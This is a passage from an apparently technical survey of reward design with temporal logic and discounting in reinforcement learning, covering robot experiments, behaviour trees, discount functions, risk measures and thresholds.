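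Some of these numbers have good sources outside reward design. The torque limit of 18 newton-metres is the peak torque of the robot's motors. The speeds at which the robot should change gait, 0.7 and 1.7 metres per second, come from the Froude number, which relates speed to leg length. Researchers use it to compare gait changes in animals of different sizes.

The length H of the time window has no such source. In the formulas, "always" covers the last H steps of 0.02 seconds each. Atasever and colleagues choose H from 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 by how well the trained robot does in validation, even though H looks like part of the requirement. With Qwen's formulas and prescribed gaits, the robot kept to its commanded speed in 100% of runs with H = 1, 61% with H = 10 and 28% with H = 30. They explain that "always" depends on the worst moment in the window, so a long window keeps the reward low well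 after the robot has corrected a mistake. The best setting in this comparison, H = 1, covers only the present step and the one before, so the specification places hardly any requirement on behavior over time.

The formulas also had no consistent advantage over Text2Reward, a method in which a language model writes the reward code directly. When the specification prescribed a gait for each speed range, the robot trained on Qwen's formulas worked at all nine test speeds, while the one trained with Text2Reward failed in every run at 1.9 metres per second and above. Without prescribed gaits, the Text2Reward robot worked at every speed, and the one trained on Qwen's formulas failed from 1.6 metres per second upwards.

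In a related system, *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model lists the events in a task video in order and writes STL formulas without numbers. Successful robot runs then supply the thresholds, for instance the 95th percentile of an error. In the reward for manipulation tasks, short formulas give feedback at every step, and a monitor gives a one-time bonus whenever the robot reaches a new stage of a longer formula. The monitor records the furthest stage reached, so the robot can't collect a bonus twice by undoing and repeating a stage.

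On four tasks with a robot arm, this method reached the goal at some point in 85.8% of episodes, compared with 81.5% for the reward functions that came with the tasks and 65.0% for Text2Reward. The share of episodes still successful at the end was 67.0% for this method, 59.5% for the supplied reward functions and 42.3% for Text2Reward.

The reward built from the specification did badly at standing a tall, narrow peg upright. The peg stood up at some point in 59% of episodes but was still standing at the end in only 5%, compared with 47% under the standard reward. The specification was stricter than the benchmark because it also required the robot to let go of the peg. Atasever and colleagues traced the failure to the tolerance for "upright", which they had fitted from successful runs. It was 15.9 degrees, but the peg tips over at 11.8 degrees, so the robot could satisfy "upright" and release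 a peg that was bound to fall. A quantile of successful runs measures how far the peg leaned in those runs, which may differ from how far it can lean unsupported.

In the same paper, Atasever and colleagues also train the four-legged robot from a video of a dog on a treadmill. The GPT-5.6 version has more than thirty numerical settings, including time limits for each gait, foot clearances, tolerances for body height and pitch, three smoothing constants and the weights of the reward terms. They list all of these as fixed in the reward code, except for a minimum number of supporting feet, which the language model chose, and the rule for discarding formulas. Ordinary reward terms for following the speed command and avoiding jerky movements remain alongside the STL reward.

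The rule for discarding formulas needs its own cut-off. The locomotion paper drops a formula if the expert's median score is negative. *Video2STL* uses the 10th percentile for the robot arm and the 5th for the four-legged robot. Only four of GPT-5.6's ten usable formulas passed for the four-legged robot.

### Temporal behaviour trees

In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) aim to derive everything the agent needs from a single specification, a tree whose leaves are STL formulas. The branches combine the formulas by requiring them in sequence, in parallel, as alternatives or a certain number of times. Their software uses the tree to derive a reward and a curriculum that trains the agent on parts of the task before the whole task.

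At each step the agent's reward is the change in the robustness score of its run so far, multiplied by a scale. This reward needs two additions. After an agent enters a hazard, the score of "always avoid the hazard" cannot recover, so it stops changing and the reward becomes zero. The first addition is therefore a penalty for each step in a hazard. In a parallel branch, the score depends on only one of the parts, so the second addition is a bonus for progress on any part. Each addition has its own scale, and the curriculum has thresholds too. For example, the agent moves on once its average score over 80 episodes exceeds 0.05 or its success rate reaches 0.8.

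In the hardest task, a point moves through a continuous arena and must reach a target while avoiding hazards. The agent trained with the method satisfied the specification in 64% of episodes. The best of five other methods reached 14%, and the other four satisfied the specification in no episodes. On a similar task in a grid, the trees reached 85% and the best alternative reached 74%.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also varied one setting at a time, in 720 training runs over these two tasks. The table shows the success rates for some settings. The defaults are a reward scale of 5, a hazard penalty of 0.5 and a shaping discount of 1, which give success rates of 0.85 on the grid and 0.64 in the arena.

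| Changed setting | Grid | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scale 1 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Reward scale 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Reward scale 10 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Hazard penalty 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Hazard penalty 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Shaping discount 0.995 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The best reward scale is 10 on the grid and 2.5 in the arena, although the task in both is to reach a target and avoid obstacles. The hazard penalty has no effect on the grid, because a collision there ends the episode before the penalty applies, but it has a large effect in the arena. Apart from its distance limits, the same formula specifies the task in both environments, but the best reward settings differ. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge that these settings need tuning.

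The last row, on the shaping discount, is the most surprising. This discount multiplies the new score before the software subtracts the old one. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that, apart from a constant, the discounted sum of rewards equals the discounted final score minus the hazard penalties. But the learning algorithm maximises exactly this sum only if the shaping discount equals the algorithm's own discount, 0.995. With the shaping discount set to 0.995, the agent failed in every arena run. This may be partly because, with a shaping discount below 1, an agent that stands still far from the target collects a small positive reward at every step.

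They also point out another limit of the proof. When chance plays a role, the policy with the highest expected score need not be the one most likely to satisfy the specification. Suppose one route clears a hazard by 0.5 metres on 80% of runs and narrowly hits it on the rest, while another always clears it by 0.3 metres. The first has an expected margin of about 0.4, so the agent prefers it to the route that never fails. To avoid this, the designer would have to cap the score for large margins and choose a value for the cap.

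### Reward design by trial and error

The usual alternative to a formula is to write a reward function, train an agent, look at what it does and revise the function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for systems in which language models carry out this loop. One of these systems, Eureka, writes several reward functions in each round, trains a policy on each, keeps the best function and revises it using training statistics. In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the policies trained on its eight reward functions ranged from never succeeding to succeeding 89% of the time.

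The benchmark compares six such systems on simulated robots and finds that further rounds bring less and less improvement. The paper suggests that this is probably because most of the reward functions are weighted sums and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. Graded logics seem to need much the same kind of tuning. Atasever and colleagues choose the window length by validation, and Krsmanović and Finkbeiner found in 720 runs that the scales matter as much as coefficients do. A sceptic can fairly say that changing the notation has not removed the need for repeated tuning.

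High scores were also a poor guide to good behaviour. Two of the paper's authors watched videos of trained policies and rated whether each completed its task and whether it did so naturally. On tasks where a simulated humanoid must walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The reference reward was at least partly at fault, because two hand-written policies scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot meant to scratch an itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

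The study had only two raters, both authors. Their ratings correlated less for naturalness (0.54) than for completion (0.83), although for the humanoid nearly every naturalness rating was 0, and both raters were confident in all of these scores.

Robots trained on temporal logic failed in a similar way. Without prescribed gaits, the four-legged robot trained on GPT-5.5's formulas kept to its commanded speed in every run, but at 0.3 metres per second it bounded with rapid steps and bounced up and down. Atasever and colleagues call the result visibly unnatural. Leaving out a requirement, in this case how the robot should walk, has the same effect in a formula as in a reward function.

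The logic may have made the omission easier to repair. The designers could add formulas about which feet should touch the ground together at which speeds, without first working out which coefficients would produce that gait. When researchers who knew the robot wrote the formulas by hand, it showed the right gait at all nine test speeds. With GPT-5.5's formulas it did so only at the five speeds up to 1.3 metres per second, and with Qwen's only at the four speeds from 1.6 upwards.

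### Numbers that the designer can check

The sceptic is right that compiling a formula into a reward does not remove its numbers, and the recent systems add more. But these numbers are not all equally hard to choose. For some of them, the designer can discover certain errors without training an agent.

| Number | Where it came from | How to check it without training |
|---|---|---|
| Torque limit of 18 newton-metres | The robot's motors | Compare it with the motors' peak torque |
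| "Upright" tolerance of 15.9 degrees | Successful robot runs | Compare it with the angle at which the peg tips |
| Window of 1 to 30 steps | Validation results | No way |
| Reward scale of 5 for behaviour trees | The researchers' default | No way |
| Taxi weights of −25 for a wrong drop-off and −1 per step | The researchers' choice | Ask passengers |

The first two numbers describe physical quantities, partly because of the logic. In a formula, the tolerance for "upright" is an angle, so the researchers could compare it with the tipping angle and see what had gone wrong. In a typical reward function, the tilt of the peg would be one term in a sum, multiplied by a coefficient such as 0.3, and the researchers could not have learned that 0.3 was too low by measuring the peg.

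The window length and the reward scale are aids to learning, whether they appear in the formula or the code. The task does not determine their values, so a designer has to find them by trial and error, as with any other setting of a learning algorithm, and may have to tune them again in each new environment.

The taxi weights are different again, because they set how bad one outcome is relative to another. With −25 for a wrong drop-off and −1 for each step, leaving a passenger in the wrong place is as bad as making the journey 25 steps longer. Attaching a formula to each weight makes it clearer what the weight applies to, but only the passengers can judge whether that trade-off is right.

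## How optimal behaviour depends on the discount function

For some tasks, every discount function leads to the same optimal behaviour, so a designer may not need to justify choosing one over another. The simplest case is reaching a single goal in a deterministic environment, where the quickest route is best under every discount function. Turner (2022) proves a similar result for rewards in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. If the environment is deterministic and only one state gives a reward, the same policies are optimal for every discount factor.

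For some combinations of goals, η also turns a delay into a score without changing the order of the runs. F_η p ∧ F_η q equals η of the later arrival time, and the server's formula equals η of the longest wait. The order stays the same even when delays are random if the designer uses the worst-case value, because the worst case of F_η p is η of the longest possible delay.

The choice starts to matter with expected values. Let P(n) be the probability that a policy has reached p by step n. The expected value of F_η p is then

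P(0)·[η(0) − η(1)] + P(1)·[η(1) − η(2)] + P(2)·[η(2) − η(3)] + …

so the discount function only sets how much weight each P(n) gets. If one policy has at least as high a P(n) as another at every step, it is at least as good under every discount function. If each policy is ahead at some steps, some discount functions favour one and some the other. A designer with a model of the environment can check this before choosing any η.

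### A quick route and a safe route

In the previous section's example, the safe route is certain to reach the goal in ten steps, while the risky route takes two steps but fails with probability 0.1. The risky route is therefore more likely to have reached the goal from step 2 to step 9, and the safe route is more likely to have reached it from step 10 onwards.

With exponential discounting, the safe route is worth γ^10 and the risky one 0.9γ². They are equal when γ^8 = 0.9, so the better route changes at γ = 0.9^(1/8) ≈ 0.987. With γ = 0.99 the safe route is better, as before. With γ = 0.98 the risky route is better, because it is worth 0.864 and the safe one 0.817.

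In general, an agent accepts d extra steps to avoid a failure probability of p only if γ^d is greater than 1 − p. The table shows the discount factor above which the safe route is better.

| Risk of failure | Safe route 8 steps longer | Safe route 80 steps longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.9914 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.9987 |
| 0.01 | 0.9987 | 0.99987 |
| 0.001 | 0.99987 | 0.999987 |

With γ = 0.99, one extra step reduces a route's value as much as a 1% risk of failure. If the risky route has a 1% risk of failure and the safe route is eight steps longer, the optimal agent takes the safe route only when γ is above 0.9987. A designer who trains agents with γ = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 will see all three take the risky route, and might wrongly conclude that the discount doesn't matter.

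The dependence on step length that Pitis noted can also change which route is optimal. Suppose an engineer makes the controller act twice as often but leaves γ at 0.99. The routes now take 20 and 4 steps, so the safe route is worth 0.818 and the risky one 0.865. The robot switches to the risky route, although neither the building nor the user's wishes have changed.

Geometric LTL gives the same sums. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) defines its operators to expire with probability θ at each step, which acts like a discount factor of 1 − θ. "Eventually reach the goal" therefore makes the safe route optimal when θ is 1% and the risky route optimal when θ is 2%. A reader needs the formula's subscript to tell which route the designer intended.

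### How often the best policy changes

The optimal route switches once as the discount factor changes. Larger environments can have many such switches. In *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Feinberg and He (2026) state that for finite MDPs with fixed rewards, the discount factors from 0 up to 1 split into finitely many intervals, and the set of optimal policies stays the same within each interval. Turner shows that at the boundary between two intervals, the policies that are optimal on either side are equally good.

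The optimal value therefore changes smoothly through a switch, while behaviour changes abruptly. Near γ = 0.987, the value of the better route is about 0.877 on both sides, but the probability of failure falls from 0.1 to 0. Feinberg and He use this smoothness to estimate the optimal value at one discount factor from the solution at another. For example, raising the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.99 can at most double the largest value of any state. Such an estimate gives little indication of whether the agent will still take the same route.

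Turner also shows that, in an environment with n states, which of two policies is better from a given starting state can change at most 2n − 1 times as the discount factor varies, or 49 times for 25 states. The total number of switches can be higher, because even a small environment has a huge number of policies. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a 1966 algorithm that covers the whole range of discount factors and lists the intervals over which the optimal policy stays the same, but in 2023 they knew of no public implementation. The last switch occurs at the Blackwell threshold, which can be extremely close to 1.

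Turner gives an exact condition for when an environment without chance allows a switch at all. Suppose a robot in a corridor can move to room A or room B, and B leads to a room C that the robot cannot reach from A in one step. Some reward function then makes the best first move depend on γ if either of these holds:

- the robot cannot move directly from the corridor to C;
- a robot in A can neither stay there nor move to B.

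For example, let A contain a reward of 0.1 and C a reward of 1, with nothing else to collect. Going to A is worth 0.1 and going to C through B is worth γ, so the best move switches from A to B as γ rises above 0.1. No switch is possible if every room is one step from every other, because the robot never has to give up a reward now for a better one later. Turner suggests that the vast majority of environments allow a switch.

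When transitions are random, the optimal policy can change with γ even if only one state gives reward. In Turner's example, an action reaches that state with probability ½, and the optimal policy changes at γ = ½. The condition γ^d = 1 − p gives the same value when the certain route is one step longer (d = 1).

Penalties can also cause switches where rewards would not. Suppose a robot must either pass through a bad state now, for one step, or enter a bad state two steps from now and stay there forever. With a penalty of 1 per step in a bad state, the total discounted penalties are 1 and γ²/(1 − γ), which are equal at γ ≈ 0.618. Above that value, the robot prefers to pass through the bad state now. Under the graded formula G_η ¬bad, the robot chooses to get stuck forever for every η, because a later first failure always scores higher. Few designers would want this, so behaviour that doesn't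 depend on the discount function can still be wrong.

### Gambles on delay

The discount function also determines how an agent chooses between a route with a predictable delay and one with an unpredictable delay, even if both always succeed.

Suppose the hospital robot can reach the ward by a ramp, which always takes 5 steps, or a lift, which takes 1 step or 9 with equal probability. Both take 5 steps on average. With γ = 0.9, the lift is worth (0.9 + 0.9^9)/2 = 0.644 and the ramp 0.9^5 = 0.590, so the robot takes the lift. Arriving four steps early gains 0.310, while arriving four steps late loses only 0.203, because each further step of delay reduces the value by less than the one before. For the same reason, under exponential discounting an uncertain delay is always worth more than a fixed delay of the same average length.

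Exponential discounting can strongly favour an uncertain delay over a certain one with the same mean, even when γ is close to 1, if the delays are long. With γ = 0.99, a delay equally likely to be 10 or 490 steps is worth 0.456, the same as a certain delay of about 78 steps, while a certain delay of 250 steps is worth only 0.081. A nurse who needs to know when the medicine will arrive would probably prefer the certain 250 steps, and no value of γ can represent that preference.

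In the logic of Almagor and colleagues, a designer can choose a discount function with a different shape. For example, η(i) = 1/(1 + (i/10)^4) stays near 1 for short delays and falls steeply around ten steps. It gives 0.9999 for 1 step, 0.941 for 5 and 0.604 for 9, so the ramp now has a value of 0.941 and the lift only 0.802.

Every discount function in LTL-disc favours some gambles on delay, at least at long delays. A function that never favoured them would have to fall at least as much at each step as at the one before, so it would eventually drop below 0, which LTL-disc does not allow. The designer can only choose where the function starts to favour gambles, and any shape that makes this start later has another drawback.

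### Preference reversals

The drawback is that the agent's ranking of two options can depend on when it compares them. Ten steps before the robot reaches the fork between lift and ramp, the delays are 11 or 19 steps for the lift and 15 for the ramp. With the last function, the lift is then worth 0.239 and the ramp 0.165, so the robot plans to take the lift but takes the ramp when it reaches the fork.

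The discount function 1/(i+1) also leads to reversals, as the economists' test of stationarity showed. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel, 2023) applies the discount functions of LTL-disc to systems with several agents, some patient and some in a hurry. In one of its examples, a house buyer may settle for a worse house early rather than wait for the best one. Suppose a house of quality 0.6 will be for sale in one month and a house of quality 1 in three months. With 1/(i+1), the buyer takes the worse house, whose discounted value is 0.30 against 0.25 for the better one. Ten months earlier, the same buyer planned to wait for the better house, whose discounted value was then 0.071 against 0.050 for the worse one.

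The economist Robert Strotz analysed time consistency in the 1950s. A person is time-consistent if a plan that is best today is still best when they reconsider it later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), which is mainly about inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour, agrees with the theorems about stationarity that only exponential discounting is time-consistent.

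Only exponential discounting preserves the ranking of two delayed qualities whenever both are delayed by the same number of extra steps. Suppose quality a after i steps is exactly as good as quality b after j steps, so that a·η(i) = b·η(j). For the ranking to stay the same when both are k steps further away, a·η(i+k) must equal b·η(j+k). Dividing the two equations gives η(j+k)/η(i+k) = η(j)/η(i). Setting i = 0 and j = 1 gives η(k+1)/η(k) = η(1)/η(0) for every k, so each step multiplies η by the same factor, which is the definition of exponential discounting.

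A reversal can lead to an outcome that the agent would have rejected at every point. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) gives the example of a smoker who can pay to quit or keep smoking and die painfully. Suppose that the cost of quitting starts at 1 and rises by 65% a year, that a painful death in ten years costs as much as quitting would cost by then, and that the smoker discounts a cost i years away by a factor of 1/(i+1). Quitting now costs 1, quitting next year costs 1.65/2 = 0.83, and quitting in two years costs 2.72/3 = 0.91, so the smoker decides to quit next year. A year later, every cost is 65% higher, so quitting next year is again the cheapest option. The smoker never quits and dies painfully, which had a discounted cost of about 13.6 at the start. With exponential discounting and a factor above 0.61, the smoker would quit at once.

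Although there is a case for time consistency, Paul Samuelson did not rely on it when he proposed exponential discounting in 1937. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) quotes his remark about the "arbitrariness" of his assumptions and argues that economists adopted the exponential form because it was easy to work with, not because rationality requires it.

Non-exponential discount functions can also describe a sensible agent. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) interprets the discount function as the probability that a reward is still available after a given delay. This function is exponential if the risk of losing the reward is known and the same at every step, but has another shape if the agent doesn't know the risk. For example, 1/(i+1) is the average of γ^i over all γ between 0 and 1, so it suits an agent that considers every γ equally likely.

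Such an agent learns from waiting. If the reward is still available after nine steps, the risk is probably low, and the agent's discount factor for the next step has risen from 1/2 at the start to 10/11. An agent that updates its beliefs this way sticks to its plans, and reverses them only if it forgets what it has learned and starts again from 1/2 at every step.

The same distinction applies to a temporal specification. The value of F_η p depends on the delay measured from the step at which the operator starts. A controller that maximises this value for the whole run never abandons its original plan, whatever η is, but unless η is exponential it may need to remember how many steps have passed. Many robots instead plan afresh at every step. If the software also restarts the count each time, a robot with η(i) = 1/(i+1) can abandon its earlier plan, as the smoker does.

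A designer who chooses a non-exponential discount function must therefore specify how the agent should treat its earlier plans. According to *Investment and Consumption without Commitment* (2007), a decision maker can carry out the plan that is best at the start by binding its later selves to it. In the house example, the buyer could sign a contract that rules out the worse house. Strotz's alternative was to choose the best plan among those the person will follow. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) takes a similar approach for agents whose discount factor changes over time. It treats the agent at each step as a separate player and looks for an equilibrium among these players.

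### Separating time from risk

When an agent maximises expected satisfaction value, η has to express how much the user dislikes both waiting and not knowing how long the wait will be. Exponential discounting sets both with a single number, γ. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) give the designer a separate setting for each.

In their method, a discount function handles delay, and the agent no longer maximises the plain average of its total discounted reward. For attitudes to risk they use, among other measures, the entropic risk measure

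−(1/β) · log E[e^(−βG)]

where G is the total discounted reward and E the average over chance. For β close to 0 this is almost the ordinary average, and the larger β is, the more weight bad outcomes get.

In a grid example by Moghimi and colleagues, an agent can go to one of six cells, which are 2 to 12 moves away. Each cell gives either a guaranteed payoff or one of two equally likely payoffs. They computed the best cell for two discount functions and three attitudes to risk, and the table shows its distance and payoff.

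| Attitude to risk | Discount 0.8^i | Discount 1/(i+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 moves, 70 or 0 | 2 moves, 40 or 0 |
| β = 0.5 | 6 moves, 40 or 10 | 10 moves, 70 or 20 |
| β = 1.5 | 8 moves, 20 for certain | 12 moves, 40 or 30 |

All six answers differ. Changing the discount function from 0.8^i to 1/(i+1) brings the neutral agent's target closer but moves both cautious agents' targets further away. A designer who knows only that one function discounts more steeply than another at the first step therefore can't predict which way behaviour will change.

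The extra parameter can remove the preference for uncertain delays. If the robot at the fork still has γ = 0.9 and the entropic measure with β = 2 is applied to the satisfaction value, the lift is now worth 0.581 and the ramp still 0.590, so the robot takes the ramp.

However, the reversals occur again, even though the discounting is exponential. Ten steps before the fork, the lift is worth 0.217 and the ramp 0.206, so the robot plans to take the lift. The measure depends on the size of the stakes, which discounting shrinks, so distant gambles look almost harmless. The two settings are therefore less separate than they seem.

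According to Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, a risk-averse agent acts at step n as if its aversion to risk had been multiplied by the discount factor n times. Its best action in a given state can therefore change from step to step, whereas an agent that maximises the ordinary average with exponential discounting needs only one action for each state. In a finite environment, the aversion eventually becomes so small that the agent can follow a fixed rule from then on. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) extends the result on finitely many switches to this setting. It gives conditions under which finitely many policies are enough to cover every point in a region of the plane formed by the discount factor and the degree of risk aversion.

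Moghimi and colleagues prevent reversals by holding the agent to the objective it had at the start, which requires it to track the time and its discounted reward so far. On 50 Atari games, they compared their agent with an earlier method that also uses hyperbolic discounting, the family to which 1/(i+1) belongs, but restarts the count at every step. Their agent scored higher on 39 games, with a median improvement of 18% across all 50. It also scored considerably higher than a version of the earlier method that received the time as an input, so the gain came from the consistent objective and not just from the extra information. The comparison covers only three training runs per game, and it shows that ignoring the clock lowers scores, not that hyperbolic discounting is better than exponential.

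In another simulation, an investor could pay for one goal halfway through and another at the end. When the late goal was worth twice as much, a risk-neutral investor with hyperbolic discounting achieved the early goal much more often than one with exponential discounting. The difference was smaller for risk-averse investors, because they took the first goal they could afford under either kind of discounting.

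In tasks without an end, the usual guarantee that planning algorithms converge does not hold for the discount function 1/(i+1), because the factor for each further step approaches 1. Moghimi and colleagues therefore cap this factor at some value below 1, which makes the discounting exponential from that point on. The designer has to choose where the cap applies, and that choice sets the exponential discount factor.

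## How optimal behaviour depends on quality functions and thresholds

Valuing a late grant at ½ instead of ¾ may not change which policy is optimal. Whether it does depends on how the designer turns the values of single runs into a value for a policy, and on where the number appears in the formula.

### Worst cases

The request formula G(req → (X grant ∨ ∇_λ F grant)) gives a run the value 1 if every request is granted promptly, λ if every request is granted but some are granted late, and 0 if some request is never granted. Changing λ from ½ to ¾ changes the values of some runs but keeps all runs in the same order, so it is an order-preserving rescaling, as is taking the square root of every value.

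An order-preserving rescaling does not change which of a policy's runs is worst or how the worst runs of different policies compare, so the policy with the best worst case stays the same. For the server, every λ strictly between 0 and 1 ranks systems that are always prompt above those that are sometimes late, and both above those that sometimes never answer. The same argument applies to the highest value that a policy reaches with probability 1. A designer who uses either measure has to get the order of the outcomes right, but not the distances between them.

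### Averages

An average depends on the distances between quality values. Suppose a run contains one request. The server can try for a prompt grant, which succeeds with probability q and otherwise loses the request, or it can use a slow method that always works. The first option has expected value q and the second has value λ, so the slow method is better exactly when λ is greater than q. With q = 0.9, the server should try for the prompt grant if λ is 0.85 and use the slow method if λ is 0.95. The optimal choice changes at q = λ, which is the break-even probability in the lottery test.

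The break-even point also depends on the number of requests, because the formula begins with "always". If the server gambles separately on each of n requests, the run has value 1 only when all n gambles succeed, so its expected value is qⁿ, while the slow method still gets λ.

| Requests in a run | λ above which the slow method is better (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
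| 50 | 0.005 |
| No limit | 0 |

With λ = ½, the server gambles if a run has five requests and plays safe if it has ten.

Under "always", promptness after the first delay also cannot raise a run's value. If the first request arrives while the server is restarting, its grant must be late, and the run's value is at most λ. If prompt grants carry any risk of losing a request, the best policy is then to delay every later grant. This holds for every λ above 0, so the designer cannot fix it by choosing a different λ.

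An average over all requests would keep the incentive, but the weighted average in LTL[F] cannot compute one, because that operator combines a fixed list of parts and a run can contain any number of requests. Almagor and colleagues report that when other researchers extended LTL with operators that average over time, model checking became undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. A long-run average would also have the opposite defect, since a million late grants at the start of an infinite run would not lower it.

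### Constants inside a formula

Rescaling the final value does not affect worst-case choices, but changing a constant inside a formula can change how runs are ranked. Almagor and colleagues describe a server that grants locks on a data structure, where a read-only lock is worth ¾ of a read-write lock. Suppose the designer also gives a late lock half the value of a prompt one and assigns a prompt refusal a value of 0.4. A late read-only lock is then worth ½ × ¾ = 0.375, which is less than a prompt refusal.

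When the server is busy, it may have to choose between a prompt refusal, worth 0.4, and a late read-only lock, worth ½ · ¾ = 0.375. With these constants it refuses. If the designer raises the factor for lateness from ½ to 0.55, the late read-only lock is worth about 0.41 and the server grants it. The choice changes even though the three constants stay in the same order and the designer still judges by the worst case, because the formula compares the product of two constants with the third.

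Taking a weighted average over parts of a system makes λ matter in the same way as averaging over chance. Of the two message servers, the faster has weight ⅔ in the overall score. Suppose both servers use the request formula with the same λ, and an engineer can choose between two configurations. In one, the fast server is always prompt and the slow one never answers, which gives ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 = ⅔. In the other, both servers are always late, which gives λ. The second configuration is better exactly when λ is greater than ⅔, although nothing in the example is random.

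A constant can also hide differences that the designer cares about. Almagor and colleagues give this formula for a scheduler, which should lose value on runs without any requests:

G(req → F(grant ⊕_½ X grant)) ∧ ¬(∇_¾ G ¬req)

If no request ever comes, the second half has value 1 − ¾ = ¼, so the run gets ¼. Otherwise the second half has value 1, and the run gets 1 if grants last two steps and ½ if they last one. Because the environment may send no requests, every scheduler has a worst-case value of at most ¼. Schedulers with one-step and two-step grants both reach exactly ¼, so a designer who judges by the worst case has no reason to prefer the better two-step scheduler. If the constant were 0.3 instead of ¾, a run without requests would get 0.7, and the worst-case value would be ½ with one-step grants and 0.7 with two-step grants.

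### Thresholds on quality formulas

A threshold removes much of this sensitivity. Almagor and colleagues prove that an LTL[F] formula with n symbols has at most 2ⁿ possible values. A basic statement has two values, a function has at most one value for each combination of its inputs, and temporal operators only select among the values of their subformulas. For the request formula with λ = ½, all thresholds above 0 and up to ½ therefore give the same verdicts as one another, and so do all thresholds above ½ and up to 1.

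They also prove that for any threshold, some ordinary LTL formula is true on exactly the runs that reach it. To build this formula, one replaces each part of the graded formula with a statement about which values that part reaches. For example, φ U ψ has a value of at least t exactly when "φ is at least t" holds until "ψ is at least t". For the request formula, a threshold of 0.3 gives G(req → F grant) and a threshold of 0.6 gives G(req → X grant). λ does not appear in these formulas because it matters only whether λ is at least as large as the threshold.

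The table shows what each threshold requires after every request in the two-step grant formula, with the first step weighted ¾ or ⅔, the two published values.

| Threshold | With weight ¾ | With weight ⅔ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A grant at either step | A grant at either step |
| 0.3 | A grant at the first step | A grant at either step |
| 0.5 | A grant at the first step | A grant at the first step |
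| 0.7 | A grant at the first step | A grant at both steps |
| 0.9 | A grant at both steps | A grant at both steps |

The choice between ¾ and ⅔ matters only if the threshold is between ¼ and ⅓ or between ⅔ and ¾. A designer who plans to use a threshold could skip both numbers and decide directly whether the grant must last two steps. The graded formula may still be worth writing because, as Almagor and colleagues show, the equivalent LTL formula can be exponentially longer.

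The gaps between possible values shrink as a formula grows. Almagor and colleagues nest averages, p₁ ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ (p₃ ⊕ …)), so that the first statement counts for a half, the second for a quarter and so on. With eleven statements the possible values are only 1/1024 apart, so small changes to the threshold can change the verdict. Expected values have no such gaps. If a server has probability p of being prompt on every request in a run and is otherwise late, its expected value with λ = ½ is p + (1 − p)/2, which can be any number from ½ to 1.

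### Discounts and thresholds as deadlines

For a single "eventually", a discount and a threshold together only set a deadline, so different pairs can be equivalent. With η(i) = 0.9^i and t = 0.5, the deadline is 6 steps, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. Squaring both gives η(i) = 0.81^i and t = 0.25, and the deadline is still 6 steps. Raising the discount and the threshold to the same positive power never changes the deadline. A designer who finds 6 steps reasonable therefore doesn't need to decide whether value falls by 10% or 19% per step.

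The equivalence does not hold for "always". Under the first pair, G_η q reaches the threshold if q first fails at step 7 or later, because 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52 and 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47. Under the second pair, q may fail at step 2, because 1 − 0.81² = 0.34, which is above 0.25. A formula such as F_η p ∧ G_η q therefore has the same deadline for p under both pairs, but requires q to hold for much longer under the first. The designer can still translate the formula into these two durations and check whether each is sensible.

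Two specifications that are equivalent for a single "eventually" can accept different behaviour when one "eventually" is nested inside another. The discount function 0.9^i with threshold t = 0.5 and the discount function 1/(i+1) with t = 1/7 both give a single "eventually" a deadline of 6 steps. Now suppose a robot must collect medicine and then deliver it, with the formula F_η(collect ∧ F_η deliver). If it collects after i steps and delivers j steps later, the value is η(i) × η(j). With 0.9^i, collecting and delivering may take 6 steps in total, however the robot divides them. With 1/(i+1), the product (i+1)(j+1) must be at most 7, so a robot that collects at once has 6 steps for the delivery, and one that collects after 2 steps has only 1.

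### Above and below the threshold

A threshold, like a time bound, makes the designer indifferent among all policies that pass. If no policy can reach it, the designer is indifferent among all policies, including those that narrowly miss.

Small changes in the threshold near the best achievable value can therefore have large effects. Suppose the robot can take the safe route of ten steps or the risky route of two steps, which fails with probability 0.1, and the designer maximises the probability of reaching the threshold. With γ = 0.99, the safe route has value 0.904. At t = 0.90 it reaches the threshold on every run, so the robot takes it. At t = 0.91 it never does, while the risky route does on 90% of runs, so the robot takes the risky route and the probability of failure rises from 0 to 0.1.

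Designers sometimes use a threshold because no best policy exists. *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system with a good state and a bad state, where the reward is positive in the good state and negative in the bad one, and an LTL formula requires infinitely many visits to the bad state. Suppose the rewards are 1 and −1 and γ = 0.9. Staying in the good state forever would earn 10 but violate the formula. A policy that obeys the formula can get arbitrarily close to 10 by delaying its visits to the bad state, but it can never reach 10, so there is always a better policy that waits longer. A policy that visits the bad state every 29 steps meets a threshold of 9.9, but no policy that obeys the formula meets a threshold of 10.

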